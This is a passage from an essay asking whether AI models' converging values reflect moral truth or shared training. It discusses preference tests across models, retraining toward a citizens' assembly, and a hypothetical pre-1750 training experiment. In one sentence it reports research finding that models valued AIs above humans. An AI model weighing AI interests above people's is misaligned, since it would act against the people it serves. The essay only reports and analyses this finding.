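Later models don't clearly share one set of values either. In October 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium asked newer models similar questions about the value of different people's lives. Their answers fell into several groups, and those from Grok 4 Fast valued people much more equally than most of the others did. The test was informal, but it suggests that developers' choices still affect the values of capable models.

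Even if the convergence is real, the models' shared training could explain it without any moral facts. The text they learn from contains a lot about what people like and fear. A model that is better at predicting text will usually be better at predicting which of two outcomes a typical writer would prefer, so models should give more similar answers as they become more capable, whether or not the typical writer is right. Companies also train their models to be polite, helpful and harmless, and some models learn from other models' answers.

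Two more of Mazeika and colleagues' results fit this explanation better than the idea that models discover moral truths. They found cases where models valued AIs above humans, which few moral realists would count as an insight. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new situations. So training can change a model's values without changing how well it understands the world.

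A realist would have better evidence if a model's values moved away from those in its training text and towards ones that people later accepted. Suppose researchers trained a series of models only on text from before 1750, when most writers took slavery for granted. If the more capable models condemned slavery more strongly, shared habits of speech couldn't easily explain the trend. An anti-realist could still say that the models had only applied the period's own ideas about cruelty and fairness more consistently, since a few writers had already used those ideas to attack slavery.
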